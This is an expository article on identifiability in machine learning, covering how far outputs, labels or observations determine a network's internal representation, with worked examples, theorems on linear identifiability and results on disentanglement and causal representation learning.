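# Identifiability of learned meanings in value learning, concept learning and interpretability

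## What it means for evidence to fix a meaning

A quantity is identifiable when an unlimited amount of evidence of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. According to Basse and Bojinov's *A general theory of identification* (2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949. The textbook case in economics is separating a supply curve from a demand curve.

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. A neural network turns its input into internal values, called its representation, and a later part of the network, called the read-out, turns the representation into an output. People interpret individual internal values as standing for things such as the colour of an object or how much an agent wants an outcome. Training usually checks only the outputs, so a network can give the right outputs while its internal values mean something other than what people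 take them to mean. Researchers have met this problem while trying to recover the hidden causes of data, infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, build networks that reason through named concepts, score the importance of input features, and reverse-engineer trained networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed 15 images at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation. Each picture was drawn by a small network that took in a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned the pixel's colour. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained the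 result by stochastic gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error) until it drew the same skull. The picture shows the colour of every pixel, so it displays each network's entire behaviour, and nobody could tell the two networks apart by asking for more outputs.

The two networks differ a great deal internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Varying one weight opens the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, and varying any single weight just distorts the picture.

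Kumar and colleagues also moved the weights in random directions, because the trained network might have the same tidy features in a rotated coordinate system, where inspecting single neurons would miss them. This test does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one still did not. The comparison covers only a few toy pictures and relies partly on subjective judgment, but one case is enough to show that networks with equal outputs can have very different internals.

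The difference also affects how much a network forgets when it is retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks of both kinds on part of their input range, towards a variation of the original pattern and then back. They measured the damage in the rest of the range. Networks with the orderly kind of representation forgot substantially less, provided the variation suited their representation.

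### The general test

A hypothesis here is a complete account of how things might be. For the skull, it is a full setting of the network's weights. Evidence is a function f that assigns to each hypothesis h what an observer would record if h were true. For the skull, f(h) is the picture. Hypotheses that would produce the same evidence form an equivalence class, and an observer who has the evidence knows only which class contains the true hypothesis.

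A property is another function, g, defined on the same hypotheses. It is identifiable from the evidence e when g(h) has the same value for every h with f(h) = e. That is, the evidence determines the answer to a question when the answer is the same for every hypothesis in the class. For example, the evidence determines whether the network draws a skull, but not whether a single weight controls the mouth, because that is true of one network in the class and false of another.

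Koopmans and Reiersol stated this test for statistical models in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (1950). Their hypotheses were "structures", each with a distribution for the unobserved variables and equations linking them to the observed ones. Two structures were equivalent if they generated the same distribution of observed variables. Basse and Bojinov removed the statistical setting. Their version requires only a set of hypotheses, a function for what someone observes and a function for what that person wants to learn.

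The class depends on f, which depends on what the observer can do. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on interpretability research, gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. An observer can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet. For the skulls, the weight sweeps serve the same purpose as the magnet. Once the evidence includes how the picture responds to changes in the weights, the two networks fall into different classes.

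### A small example: ab = 6

Suppose the hypotheses are all pairs of real numbers (a, b), and the evidence is their product, which is 6. The equivalence class is a curve with two branches, one containing (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, ½), and the other containing (−2, −3).

Neither a nor b is identifiable, since each takes many values along the curve. Their product is trivially identifiable, and so is the fact that a and b have the same sign. The sign of a is not identifiable, because the curve includes both (2, 3) and (−2, −3). If we also know that b is positive, only the branch where a is positive remains, so the sign of a becomes identifiable, but the size of a still isn't.

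Knowing more about b also narrows the size of a. If b lies between 1 and 3, then a lies between 2 and 6. This is partial identifiability, where the evidence excludes some values but leaves several. Basse and Bojinov call the set of remaining values the identification region. Economists call this situation set identification, and use point identification for cases where only one value remains. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) lists these terms along with about two dozen related ones.

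Whether a quantity is identifiable can also depend on the evidence observed, even when the assumptions stay the same. If b is still assumed to be positive, a product of 6 does not identify a, but a product of 0 does, because a must then be 0.

You can turn any pair on the curve into any other by multiplying a by some non-zero number c and dividing b by c. The evidence therefore determines the pair *up to* this rescaling. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, in which a model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two parameter settings that yield the same distribution are equivalent under that relation.

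How informative it is to identify something up to a transformation depends on what the transformation leaves unchanged. Identifying a single number up to rescaling shows only that it is not zero. If two numbers are rescaled by the same factor, their ratio is also fixed. For example, if a₁b = 6 and a₂b = 3, neither a₁ nor a₂ is identifiable, but a₁ is twice a₂ under every hypothesis that fits.

The same arithmetic applies to networks, with matrices in place of numbers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two linear layers, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. The hidden representation is W₁x, but only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation without changing any output. The paper derives the full set of solutions with the lowest possible error and shows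 that their hidden representations can be almost anything. For a task about the places of items in a hierarchy, it presents an optimal solution in which the items' representations trace the outline of an elephant.

They then also required the sum of the squared weights to be as small as possible. This fixes the representations of the training inputs up to rotation and reflection. Rotating or reflecting a set of points does not change the inner products between them, so the table of similarities between items becomes identifiable, although individual coordinates do not. In the ab = 6 example, this corresponds to minimising a² + b², which leaves two mirror-image solutions, a = b = √6 and a = b = −√6. Requiring small weights is an extra assumption, like requiring b to be positive, and the outputs alone do not support it.

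Some properties are preserved under a much larger class of transformations. In many language models, the step from the representation of "easy" to that of "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map can change lengths and angles, but it keeps parallel lines parallel. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if models give the same probabilities for the next word, certain linear properties hold in all of them or in none. Under those conditions, a researcher who finds such a property in one model can conclude that the others have it too.

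### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix a failure of identifiability. If the product ab is 6 and the measurements of it are noisy, a larger sample gives a better estimate of 6, but every pair (a, b) with that product still fits equally well. Koopmans and Reiersol separate this problem from a shortage of data by assuming exact knowledge of the distribution of the observed variables, which is the most that any sample could provide.

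Their own example shows that identifiability may have little to do with sample size. Two quantities are related by a straight line, and an investigator wants to find its slope but can observe both quantities only with normally distributed errors. If the true quantities are also normally distributed, the observations follow a joint normal distribution, which is fully described by five numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. Any slope can reproduce those five numbers if the spread in the true quantities is small enough and suitable errors make up the rest, so even an infinite sample would not determine the slope. If the true quantities are not normally distributed, the slope is identifiable. Normal errors contribute nothing to skewness or to the finer features of a distribution's shape, so those features come from the true quantities alone, and comparing them across the two observed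 variables gives the slope.

Training can also stop short of the optimum. A procedure that searches for a and b may halt at a product of 5.8, which is outside the equivalence class. Further training may fix that, but it won't show which of the pairs whose product is 6 is correct. It is harder to notice the opposite mistake of assuming that the evidence determines a because repeated runs agree. If gradient descent starts at a = b = 1 and takes small steps, symmetry keeps the two numbers equal until they reach √6, about 2.45. Every run from that starting point gives the same a because of the procedure, and the evidence supports 2.45 no more than it supports 2 or 12.

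Finally, the true hypothesis may not be among those under consideration. If b is negative, someone who assumes it is positive will find that the sign of a is identifiable, but will infer the wrong sign. No observation could reveal the mistake, because a positive b is compatible with any product. A negative product would, however, refute the assumption that a and b are both positive. Koopmans and Reiersol call an assumption "observationally restrictive" when it excludes some distribution that the wider model allows, and only such assumptions can be tested. They also warn against choosing assumptions just to make the answer identifiable. "Scientific honesty", they say, requires basing assumptions on prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly on simplicity. The warning matters because nearly every positive result about identifiability depends on assumptions, and the most important ones are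 often hard to check.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Several training runs can arrive at the same representation without it being the right one. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical from structural identifiability.

Statistical identifiability concerns only the trained models. Two parameter settings that both minimise the expected loss (the average error over the whole data distribution) may have different representation functions, r and r′. The model is statistically identifiable up to a group of transformations, such as rotations, if for every such pair some transformation t in the group makes t(r′) equal to r. Nelson and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε, so t(r′) need only be within ε of r.

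Structural identifiability assumes that a latent variable u, which nobody observes directly, helps produce the data. It requires every minimiser's representation to equal u, or come within ε of it, after some transformation from the group. Whether a true u exists is a further question. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the term in *On Structural Identifiability* with a broader use, for the question of how much one can learn about a system's internal structure from input-output measurements.

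Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. In the exact case, if t(r) = u and t′(r′) = u, then applying t′ followed by the inverse of t maps r′ to r. If the permitted transformations form a group, this composition is also permitted. With a tolerance, the two errors add up, and their sum is multiplied by the most that the transformations can stretch distances.

The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with ordinary regression. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line, which cannot represent the curve. With unlimited data there is exactly one best line, y = x − 1/6. Every run that reaches the optimum therefore gives the same slope, 1, while the slope of the true curve rises from 0 to 2.

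The representations of real networks match only partly. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the average distance between their representations as a fraction of the width of the representation space. The distance was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid alignment and 0.131 after the best linear map. Most of the improvement comes from undoing a rotation, but the representations still differ after the best linear map. Two runs are also weak evidence for a definition that covers every minimiser, particularly when both come from the same training procedure. Any general claim has to rest on the paper's theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

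Some ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ambiguity tolerance" for the differences between hypotheses that don't affect a given use. For example, any pair on the curve will do for someone who will only ever need the product ab, but not for someone who needs a itself.

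## What correct predictions reveal about a representation

We can write a network as a representation h followed by a read-out c, so that its prediction for an input x is c(h(x)). Supervised training fits these predictions to known labels. The read-out uses only part of h. Under some conditions, the predictions determine that part up to a linear map, but they leave much else about h undetermined.

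### Information that the read-out ignores

In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) applied the general test for identifiability to pairs (h, c), with the predictions as the evidence. He proved that a property of h passes the test exactly when some rule computes it from the predictions alone.

If such a rule exists, two pairs with the same predictions must get the same value. Conversely, if pairs with the same predictions always have the same value, the rule is to pick any pair with the given predictions and use its value. The expected loss is calculated from the predictions and the distribution of labels, so it cannot determine anything that the predictions leave undetermined.

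Many properties that people care about fail this test. Given any pair (h, c) and any function q of the input, we can build a new representation (h(x), q(x)) and a new read-out that applies c to the first part and ignores the second. The prediction is still c(h(x)) for every input x, so we can't tell from the predictions or the loss whether the representation contains q.

Suppose the network classifies birds and q(x) is the background of the photograph. Appending q makes the representation larger, so the predictions can't show how far the network has compressed its input. They also can't show whether the representation is invariant to a change in the photograph, because a change that alters q alters the new representation even if h stays the same. Nor can they show what a probe, a small classifier trained to decode some fact from a representation, would find. A probe would easily decode the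 background from the new representation, although the background affects no prediction.

Sevetlidis measured how much such scores can change. On OfficeHome, a set of object pictures in several visual styles, a probe identified the style correctly 66.7% of the time. After he appended the style label to the representation, the probe was right every time, and the model's predictions stayed the same. The construction guarantees this result, so it illustrates the proof but adds no evidence for it.

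The argument works only if the enlarged pair is among the hypotheses. Excluding it can make some properties identifiable. For instance, if c never sends two different representations to the same output, then rotating the picture changes the representation exactly when it changes the prediction, so we can check whether h is invariant to rotation by looking at outputs.

### Bird classifiers with similar accuracy

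People don't deliberately append a background label to real networks, so ordinary training may leave less freedom than this. Sevetlidis tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures labelled by type of bird (waterbird or landbird), with either water or land in the background. He trained a ResNet-18 ten times with each of five methods. One was standard training. Two added a bottleneck that limits the information in the representation, one penalised changes in the representation when the picture is altered, and one pulled together the representations of pictures with the same label. For each run he chose the settings that came closest to standard training in validation accuracy and loss.

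| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on worst group | Probe accuracy for background | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the representations spread. It varies about twentyfold while accuracy varies by 1.3 percentage points. The background is harder to decode after either kind of bottleneck, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background does not improve. A probe that finds less background information is therefore no sign that the predictions depend less on the background. (The worst-group figures vary by 8 to 12 points between runs, so their order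 means little.)

These networks have similar accuracy but not identical predictions. Their average loss ranges from 0.298 to 0.375, so some of the internal differences may correspond to differences in output. The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the representation, but the support for the claim about identical predictions comes from the construction with q.

### Why labels can fix a representation up to a linear map

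Suppose the read-out is linear, like the last layer of most classifiers. It gives each class y a score u_y · h(x), where u_y is a vector of weights. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If U is the matrix whose rows are the vectors u_y, the predicted probabilities are softmax(Uh(x)).

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that a vector z of n latent variables produces each input through a continuous and invertible process. Each input then corresponds to exactly one z, so we can write h(z) for the input's representation. The paper also assumes that the true label probabilities are softmax(Wz) for some matrix W, so the log-odds between any two labels are a linear function of z.

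Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the network gives to the correct label. We can derive the form of the best possible network in four steps.

1. The expected cross-entropy is the uncertainty that the labels would have even for someone who knew z, plus a measure of mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities. The mismatch is zero only when they are equal. Let r be the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions in z that affect the label probabilities. If h has at least r dimensions, some network achieves zero mismatch, so every optimal network must achieve it too. Hence softmax(Uh(z)) = softmax(Wz).

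2. Take two classes, y and y′, and compare the log of the ratio of their probabilities on each side. The totals in the denominators cancel, which leaves (u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y′) · z, where w_y is the row of W for class y.

3. The scores Uh(z) and Wz can therefore differ only by an amount that is the same for every class, and softmax is blind to such an amount. Subtract the average row from every row of U, and do the same for W. No probability changes, and the centred scores must now agree exactly, so Uh(z) = Wz. (Zhou and Klindt's proof treats U as already centred at the optimum. The loss does not force this, but anyone can centre U afterwards.)

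4. Split h(z) into a part that U uses and a part ν(z) that U sends to zero. Undoing U on the part it uses gives h(z) = Az + ν(z), where A = U⁺W and U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of U.

This is the first of Zhou and Klindt's four theorems. The part of the representation that the read-out uses is linear in z, no matter how nonlinear the process that turned z into pictures or text. If all n latent variables affect the labels independently, so that r = n, then A loses no information and a linear probe can recover each variable.

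Two networks can make the same optimal predictions with different units. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its brightness, and let three classes have the scores z₁, z₂ and −z₁ − z₂. One optimal network has two units that hold z₁ and z₂. Another has two units that hold z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and its linear read-out produces the same three scores by taking half the units' sum, half their difference and the negative of the first unit. No single unit in the second network represents size, but half the sum of its units does. A two-unit network that stored z₁³ in place of z₁ could not produce these scores, because a linear read-out can't take a cube root.

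This result depends heavily on the assumption about W. If the log-odds are linear in size, they are not linear in the logarithm of size, so the theorem identifies size as the "true" variable only because it assumes that the log-odds are linear in the true variables. The assumption also rules out labels that are certain given the input, since softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The appended q is consistent with this result. If we give the example a third unit that holds q and has zero weight in every row of U, q becomes part of ν. Under the theorem, the predictions determine Az, but the only constraint on ν is that U sends it to zero.

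How much of h is free depends on the number of classes. With K classes there are K − 1 independent log-odds, so the labels can fix at most K − 1 directions. Waterbirds has two classes, so its labels fix at most one direction in h, which has 512 dimensions in a standard ResNet-18. The fall in effective rank from 35.7 to 1.8 with no loss of accuracy is therefore unsurprising.

### Comparing one trained network with another

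Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) used the log-odds argument before Zhou and Klindt did, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, to compare two trained networks. If the second network's read-out replaces W and its representation replaces z, the same cancellation applies. If both networks give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other.

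The theorem requires enough variety among the labels. If the representation has M dimensions, there must be M pairs of labels whose weight vectors have linearly independent differences in both networks. A classifier therefore needs at least M + 1 classes. This condition rules out ν, because the read-out then uses every direction of h.

The theorem assumes nothing about where the data came from, so it does not show that either network has found the true latent variables. Roeder and colleagues built on work by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, who made stronger assumptions about how the data arise and showed that a particular classification task then recovers the true latent variables up to a linear map and a shift. That line of work began with the problem of recovering hidden causes without labels.

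Roeder and colleagues first checked the theorem on a simulated problem with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, where a linear map closely aligned the representations of two trained networks. They then trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs. The networks' representations became more alike, up to a linear map, with more data and with larger networks. They also compared the four published sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more alike than the three earlier layers they examined, as the theorem would suggest, because only the last layer feeds a linear read-out.

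The GPT-2 comparison goes beyond what they had proved, because the four models have representations of different sizes and do not give identical probabilities. Marconato and colleagues dealt with the difference in size for models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model computes one vector for the text so far, has one vector for each possible next token, and scores a token by taking the dot product of the two. Some components of these vectors don't affect the differences between scores. For example, if the text vectors span three dimensions but the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane, the part of each text vector perpendicular to the plane has no effect on those differences in score.

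Once those components are removed, two models give the same probabilities for every text if and only if suitably matched invertible linear maps relate what remains. Both models then have the same number of remaining dimensions, whatever size their designers chose. The removed components can differ in any way, so they play the same role as ν.

Researchers often plot language models' representations after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, and see parallel lines between related words. If the components that don't affect the predictions varied a lot, they would dominate these plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues therefore infer that those components must be small in models where the pattern appears. Equal predictions don't require them to be small, so something else must be responsible, perhaps the choice of dimension, the architecture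 or the training algorithm.

An approximate result also holds for earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues assume that the network's outputs are identifiable and that the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two optimal networks then have the same representation up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The error is zero when the later layers preserve distances exactly.

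This condition excludes appended information. A read-out that ignores q maps two representations that differ only in q to the same output, which shrinks the distance between them to zero. But the condition is difficult to test in a real network, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. All these theorems are also about networks that reach the optimum, and networks that only come close can differ from one another far more than their predictions suggest.

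### From matching networks to recovering latent variables

Proving that a classifier recovers the true latent variables requires an assumption about how those variables relate to the labels. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) gave such an account for ordinary classifiers before Zhou and Klindt did. In its model, the latent variables lie on a sphere and each class c has a centre v_c. The latent vectors z for that class are spread around the centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster.

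If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class c given z as the softmax of κ v_c · z. That is softmax(Wz) with κv_c as the rows of W, so the linear result follows as before. The centres must also be spread out enough to span the space, which takes at least d + 1 classes for d dimensions.

Reizinger and colleagues simulated data of this form and measured how much of the variance in the true latent variables a linear map could recover from the trained network. With 100 classes and 1,000 samples, the map recovered 99.8% for five latent variables, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. With five variables and much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), it recovered only 65.5%. All of these runs satisfied the assumptions about the data, so the shortfall must come from limited data or imperfect training. When they broke the assumptions by drawing the latent variables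 from a normal distribution, the map still recovered 99.6%, but with a Laplace distribution it recovered only 85.4%.

They also trained classifiers on image collections with known factors of variation. In Shapes 3D, a set of computer-drawn objects, a linear decoder's estimates of object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true sizes when it used the trained network's representation, and 0.21 when it used raw pixels. In real photographs of a robot arm, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71 with the representation and 0.44 with raw pixels.

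These results are impressive, but the theorem does not explain all of them. In dSprites, another of the collections, the labels are three shapes, and each shape appears equally often at every position. Position then carries no information about the label, and three classes can fix at most two directions anyway. The network's representation nevertheless gave a correlation of 0.99 for position. That information lies outside what the labels determine, so its presence must reflect something about the architecture, the training or the images themselves. (Raw pixels already gave 0.92.)

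For photographs from ImageNet, the authors had no true latent variables to compare with, so they used human annotations of features such as pose and texture. Linear decoders predicted most of these features better than chance from two trained networks. The decoders could also predict a few, such as whether a picture is unusually dark, from raw pixels or an untrained network.

### When the representation is too small

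The linear result holds only if h has at least as many dimensions as the rank of W. If h has fewer, the best network is in general nonlinear in the latent variables, as Zhou and Klindt prove in their second theorem.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a linear representation Az is optimal. Because A has too few rows, it sends some directions in z to zero. Along those directions the network predicts equal probabilities for all classes, although the true probabilities change. At an optimum, no small local change to h can reduce the loss. For this to hold along a whole line of such z, a certain weighted sum of exponentials must be zero everywhere on the line, which forces every class to have the same read-out weights. The network would then predict equal probabilities for every input, and shifting those predictions slightly towards the true probabilities would reduce the loss, so Az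 cannot be optimal.

The proof requires the interior of the data to include values of z that A maps to zero. This can fail when the latent variables can't be negative, since an encoder that adds two positive numbers never outputs zero. Zhou and Klindt still found the predicted pattern in simulations. They used a W of rank 8, three distributions of latent variables (one of them non-negative), and representations with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions. A nonlinear encoder always matched the true probabilities better than a linear one when the representation had fewer than 8 dimensions, and both matched them almost perfectly when it had 8 or 10.

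A linear probe can therefore mislead in a small representation. The network may contain as much information about a latent variable as its size allows, but in a curved form that the probe misses.

### From mixtures to single variables

Even in the favourable case, the labels don't determine whether the units hold size and brightness separately or hold mixtures of them. Zhou and Klindt's other two theorems give conditions for recovering the individual variables.

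The third theorem applies when the representation has as many units as there are latent variables and every latent variable affects the labels. It assumes that the latent variables and the units' activations are non-negative, and that the latent variables are independent and exponentially distributed within each class. It also assumes that the classes are equally common and that the product of the exponential rates is the same for each class. The theorem concerns the optimal network with the lowest energy (average squared activation). It fixes the total variance of the activations within classes, because otherwise a network could shrink its activations indefinitely and enlarge U to compensate.

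Under these conditions each unit holds one latent variable, multiplied by a positive constant. In the earlier example, a unit that holds z₁ − z₂ can be negative, so the constraint excludes it. A unit that holds z₁ + z₂ is allowed, but its square contains the term 2z₁z₂, which is positive on average and adds to the energy. In the general proof, all such cross terms are non-negative, and the lowest energy requires every one of them to be zero, which happens only when no unit mixes two variables. Since A is invertible, no two units can hold the same variable either.

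Zhou and Klindt tested this with five latent variables and 100 classes. All their networks recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to a linear map. The networks moved towards one variable per unit only when the latent variables were sparse and non-negative and the units were also non-negative, and they did so slowly. Zhou and Klindt scored each run by matching units to variables and averaging the correlations. Only 3 of 10 runs reached an average of 0.90 within a million training steps without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, but all 10 did with a weight decay of 0.03.

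In further tests, a network with the same weight decay whose units could be negative still scored 0.968, so keeping the units nonnegative was not essential there. The sign of the latent variables mattered much more. When the researchers flipped signs at random with probability 0.1, the score fell from 0.994 to 0.770, and with probability 0.5 to 0.049. Many natural quantities can be positive or negative, so this sensitivity to sign seriously limits the result.

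The fourth theorem covers labels that depend on fewer mixtures than there are latent variables. The mixtures are Mz, where M has r rows and n columns and r is less than n. The part of the representation that the read-out uses, Az, loses exactly the same information as Mz. Recovering n numbers from r mixtures is normally impossible, but it becomes possible if the latent variables are sparse, with at most k of them non-zero at a time.

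The condition is that M sends no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero. If two different sparse vectors gave the same mixtures, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and M would send it to zero, contradicting the condition. So only one sparse z fits each representation. This is the principle behind compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from a small number of measurements.

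In a simulation with 16 latent variables and 8 mixtures, ordinary linear regression recovered about half of the variance, as expected with 8 dimensions out of 16. A method that searched for sparse solutions recovered nearly all of it when one, two or three variables were active at a time, but it was given the matrix A, which nobody has for a real network. When Zhou and Klindt had an algorithm learn the directions from the activations alone, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and notably lower with more. Users of sparse autoencoders therefore need a stronger guarantee than the uniqueness of z for a known A, because those networks also have to learn the directions.

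### Tests on language models and monkeys

The true latent variables behind photographs and text are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested indirectly whether the clearest units in real networks each hold one latent variable. If they do, another network trained on similar data should contain matching units. They automatically scored each unit on how easily one can recognise what it responds to, and found its strongest correlation with any single unit in the other network. They then checked whether units with higher scores had better matches.

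Among four image networks, they did in all 12 comparisons (each pair of networks in both directions). The same pattern appeared more weakly among three language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, on the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. The researchers also compared recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that had looked at the same 3,200 images, with 58 neurons from one animal and 110 from the other. The correlations between score and match were 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.0986) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.312), and neither is statistically significant.

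The results for artificial networks agree with the theory, but there is a simpler possible explanation. A unit that responds mostly to noise has no recognisable meaning and no close match in any other network. A few such units would produce a positive correlation between recognisable meaning and close matches, even if no unit in either network had recovered a latent variable.

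## Recovering hidden causes from observations

Labels can determine a representation up to a linear map, but only for latent variables that affect the labels. Causal representation learning tries to recover all the latent variables behind a set of observations and the causal links between them, usually without labels. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) gives two examples. In microscope images of cells treated with drugs, the observations are pixels and the latent variables are features of the cell that the drugs alter. In gene-expression data, the observations are the activity levels of many genes, and the latent variables are biological processes that each affect a group of genes.

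In the standard set-up, latent variables z = (z₁, …, z_d) produce an observation x = g(z). The mixing function g is the same for every observation and is usually invertible, so no two values of z give the same x. The latent variables may also influence each other. In the causal graph, each variable has an arrow from each of its direct causes, called its parents. Its value depends on its parents and its own noise. The researcher sees only x and has to work out g, z and the graph.

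Without further assumptions, nobody can recover the latent variables z from observations produced by an unknown mixing function g. For any invertible function m, the latent variables m(z) with the mixing function g(m⁻¹(·)) produce the same observations as z with g. Assumptions about the distribution of z can exclude some choices of m, because m(z) has to satisfy them too. The oldest such assumption is that the latent variables are independent.

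### Rotating two normal variables

Suppose an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The variables r₁ and r₂ are both normal with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So r₁ and r₂ have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. A model whose units hold r₁ and r₂ can undo the rotation inside its mixing function and generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. The pictures alone therefore cannot distinguish size and brightness from these two mixtures, or from the mixtures produced by rotating through any other angle.

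This happens because the joint density of independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin. If z₁ and z₂ were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pairs would fill a square, and the rotation would turn it into a diamond. In the diamond, r₂ must be 0 when r₁ takes its largest value, so r₁ and r₂ are not independent. When the mixing is linear, independent latent variables that are not normally distributed are identifiable up to order and scale, and independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover them. The normal distribution is also the difficult case in Koopmans and Reiersol's example of the straight line.

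### Nonlinear mixing

In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that independence is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. The rotation then works for other distributions too, in three steps:

1. Replace each latent variable by the standard normal value at the same percentile.
2. Rotate the resulting normal variables.
3. Replace each rotated value by the value at the same percentile of the original distribution.

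The variables remain independent throughout and end with their original distributions, but each is now a function of both z₁ and z₂. For the evenly spread variables, this procedure maps the square onto itself while rearranging the points inside it. Only a nonlinear mixing function can compensate for the stretching in steps 1 and 3.

A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one of its units. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method given only the observations x therefore cannot determine whether its units hold the true variables or a complete mixture of them.

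The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real pictures might have some structure that helps a particular method recover the true factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of pictures with known factors, such as shape and position. All the models were variational autoencoders, in which an encoder turns each picture into a distribution over latent values, a decoder rebuilds the picture from a sample, and a penalty keeps the encoder's distributions close to a fixed one. They compared six methods that adjust the training objective to encourage disentanglement, each at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds per strength, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

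The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Runs with a poor setting but a good seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting but a poor seed. We would expect this if many solutions fit the pictures equally well and the starting point determines which one the model learns, although imperfect training could also contribute.

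All six scores require the true factors, which a user with unlabelled pictures does not have. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable substitute among quantities the user could calculate, such as the error in rebuilding the pictures. They also took the setting that had scored best elsewhere and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same data and score but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score was also different, which is little better than chance.

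Disentangled representations also did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. The researchers are cautious about this finding because few of their models were well disentangled. The disentanglement scores are also imperfect. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

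### Degrees of recovery

A positive result needs stronger assumptions or more evidence. Some assumptions restrict g. For example, Moran and Aragam describe results that require "anchor features", which are observed features that each depend on only one latent variable. If one pixel depends on brightness alone, a unit that mixes brightness with size cannot replace the brightness variable. Most recent work instead adds evidence by observing how the data change across times, views or experiments.

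These results differ in how much they recover. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, distinguish four levels:

| What the evidence determines | Remaining freedom | Example of units that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A block of variables | Any invertible function of the whole block | Two units hold size and brightness in a curved mixture, with no trace of position |
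| A linear mixture of a block | An invertible linear map and a shift | One unit holds size plus brightness, another holds size minus brightness |
| Single variables | Order, and an invertible function of each variable | One unit holds the cube of size, another holds the cube of brightness |
| Single variables up to order and scale | Order, rescaling and a shift | One unit holds twice the size, another holds brightness with its sign reversed |

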